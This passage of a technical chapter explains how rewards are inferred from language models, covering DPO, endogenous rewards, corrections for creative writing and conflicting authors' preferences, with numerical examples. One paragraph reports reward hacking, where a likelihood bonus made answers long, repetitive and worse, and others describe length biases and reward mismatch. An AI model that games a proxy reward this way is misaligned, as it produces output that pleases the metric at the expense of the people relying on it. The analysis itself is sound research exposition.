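The reward is now a log-ratio of two policies. If training doubles the probability of "not bad." from 0.15 to 0.30, the inferred reward for that sentence is 0.69 higher than for a sentence whose probability stayed the same. With zero reward, the optimal policy is the reference model rather than uniformly random choice, so the reward doesn't include preferences already present in the reference model.

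### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Developers then train the language model to maximise that reward, with the penalty just described. They usually assume that people follow the softmax rule for two options, preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R(y_w)-R(y_l))$, where $R$ is the total reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

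In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and others showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. If we replace $R$ with the log-ratio, the constant $v(x)$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt. The language model can then learn directly from the comparisons by minimising

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

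This method is called *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. For example, suppose people prefer the first of two answers 75% of the time, so their rewards differ by $\ln 3$. If the reference model gives the answers equal probability, the best-fitting model makes the first answer three times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, but $3^{10}\approx 59{,}000$ times as likely at a temperature of 0.1.

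The 2023 derivation treated a whole answer as one action. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same method token by token and examined each token's log-ratio. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job to a management position. The log-ratios were lower at the wrong details and barely changed elsewhere, although the training comparisons were only between whole summaries.

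A token's log-ratio can help locate an error even though the reward for a single token is ambiguous. Like the dopamine signal considered earlier, the log-ratio is the same for every compatible reward. It measures how much the token changes how well the whole text is likely to turn out, so it doesn't show how much people mind that particular word.

Rafailov and colleagues also searched for the most probable summary by keeping several candidates at each step. Keeping five improved the win rate by 10–15%, as judged by the language model GPT-4, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse. A more thorough search should find summaries that score higher on the learned reward (including the penalty), so the decline suggests that this reward didn't match GPT-4's judgments.

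In theory, DPO and a separate reward model can represent the same preferences, but they don't learn them equally well. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether rewards are higher for the answer that suits a user's stated preference. A separate reward model ranked 62.68% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.38% for the log-ratio of a DPO model from the same family and 50% for guessing.

### A reward inside every language model

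Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, ask whether a model could supply a reward without any comparisons. They read the logits as $Q$ and solve for the token rewards, which they call the *endogenous reward*. These rewards sum to the log-probability of the text plus a constant for the prompt, as derived above. They describe the result as a reward model already present in any language model trained to predict the next token. The general theorem does guarantee such a reward, but it also guarantees one for a model with random, untrained weights, so we need other evidence that the reward matches what people value.

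Their two theorems assume that the training text comes from an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model exactly. The first also assumes that the people who judge the answers share the expert's reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the log-probability of any token. Under these assumptions, the first theorem bounds the error when the endogenous reward is used to predict the probability of preferring one answer to another. For answers of $H$ tokens, this error is at most $\lambda H\varepsilon/2$. For 500-token answers at a temperature of $\lambda = 1$, the bound is informative only if the log-probability error is below 0.004 for every token, including tokens that hardly anyone would write.

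The second theorem shows that a model trained to maximise the endogenous reward falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to $H\varepsilon$, while the bound for plain imitation is proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning helps, but both results are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall.

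On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward ranks the better of two answers higher, the endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that needed no training scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward scored 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code.

These scores are weaker support for the theory than they seem. The rewards came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't come from human text alone. Li and colleagues also gave later tokens less weight, with each token from the 50th on counting only 3% as much as the first. With unequal weights, the soft values no longer cancel, so the score depends on the arbitrary constant in each state's logits, which the training text doesn't determine.

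On the newer test, the endogenous reward lost its advantage over other training-free methods. Zhou and Li, one of whom was first author of *Generalist Reward Models*, found that it was correct on 61.30% of pairs, compared with 66.81% for a method that asks the same language model to verify each answer and 69.97% for the best trained reward model.

### Likely text and good text

If we train a model on its own endogenous reward and keep the entropy bonus at the same temperature, the optimal policy is the model we started with. Training changes the model only if we reduce or remove the bonus, and the model then moves towards the most likely texts. This helps if the variety in the original text comes from mistakes, but hurts if the variety is part of what makes the writing good.

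In maths, variety often comes from mistakes. Training on the endogenous reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five maths tests from 33.0 to 38.8. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that the same kind of training made creative writing more predictable and less varied. They asked three language models to pick out exceptionally well-written sentences from 10,000 texts. The endogenous reward for those sentences averaged −1.11 per token, slightly below the −1.08 for ordinary sentences.

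Their correction compares a model $\pi_s$ that has been fine-tuned on good writing with the same model $\pi_b$ before the fine-tuning. The corrected reward for a token is

$$\ln\pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^c\,\ln\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b},$$

where $k$ and $c$ are positive constants. The added term favours tokens that became more likely during the fine-tuning, unless they are almost certain anyway. On a test of long-form writing, the fine-tuned model scored 83.1. Training on the endogenous reward raised this to 84.5, and training on the corrected reward raised it to 86.3. Likelihood was therefore of some use even for writing, at least according to the language models that judged it.

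Rewarding likelihood can also make answers much worse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment with a bonus for a high average log-probability per token. The average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Rewarding the total instead of the average favors short answers, because each extra token can only lower the total.

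Even with a perfect estimate of the writers' policy, the most common sentence may not express the most common opinion. Suppose 90% of reviewers praise the soup in a hundred equally common ways, and the other 10% all write "awful". Each sentence of praise then has a probability of 0.9%, so at a temperature of 1 the inferred reward for "awful" is about 2.4 higher than for any sentence of praise. This is the red and blue bus problem again, with paraphrases in place of buses.

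### Many authors with different aims

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the endogenous reward depends on treating the training text as near-optimal expert demonstrations. But the text comes from many people who want different things. Suppose sellers write 80% of the answers to "Is this supplement safe?" and say yes 90% of the time, while doctors write the other 20% and say yes 10% of the time.

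A model that predicts these answers perfectly gives "yes" a probability of 74%, which implies that the reward for "yes" is 1.05 higher than for "no" at a temperature of 1. The difference is 2.20 for the sellers alone and −2.20 for the doctors alone. The inferred difference matches neither group's, and it is also lower than their average weighted by how much they write, which is 1.32. If the sellers posted more often, the inferred reward for "yes" would rise even though nobody's preferences had changed.

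The difficulty remains even with a single author, because people often write to get something from their readers. Someone who writes "please call me" presumably wants a call, but the state contains only the text, so the observer infers a reward for writing the request. This is like confusing the act reward with the Home reward. A program that optimised the inferred reward would keep writing the request even if the reader never called.

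One reply is to tell the model whose preferences to represent. *Generalist Reward Models* tested this with instructions for four fields. The endogenous reward's accuracy on academic comparisons was 76.89% with the instruction for academic work, but only 32.00% with the instruction for literature and art. The reward therefore depends on the instruction and is not a fixed blend of all authors' preferences. In the supplement example, asking for a doctor's answer could recover the doctors' preference for "no" if the model can tell doctors from sellers who pose as doctors, but someone still has to decide that doctors are the right people to ask.

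Developers can also choose better demonstrations. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 100,000 selected examples. As a reward, they used the log-ratio of the finished model's probabilities to those of a copy saved halfway through training. When they changed an overtime rate in one maths answer from 1.2 to 2.2 times normal pay, the wrong digit received a low reward. Many of their demonstrations came from other language models, so the reward did not come only from human text.

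They chose the log-ratio partly to avoid favouring short answers, but log-ratios can favour long ones. *LaSeR* (2025) scored 32 attempts at a competition maths problem by the log-ratio between a model trained to reason and its base model. Longer attempts tended to have higher log-ratios, even though wrong solutions are generally longer than correct ones.

A third reply is to add comparisons. In *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fit one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons, with a weight $\alpha$ on the demonstrations. They argue that demonstrations alone can't reveal precise preferences, especially about safety, where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers matters. Their method beat DPO and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback by large margins, particularly when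 good comparisons were scarce.

Comparisons add information that text lacks, because a reader can prefer an answer that few people would write. But readers and writers may want different things. If 80% of readers prefer "no" as the answer to the supplement question while 74% of the written answers are "yes", no single reward fits both at the same temperature. The choice of $\alpha$ then determines which answer gets the higher fitted reward.
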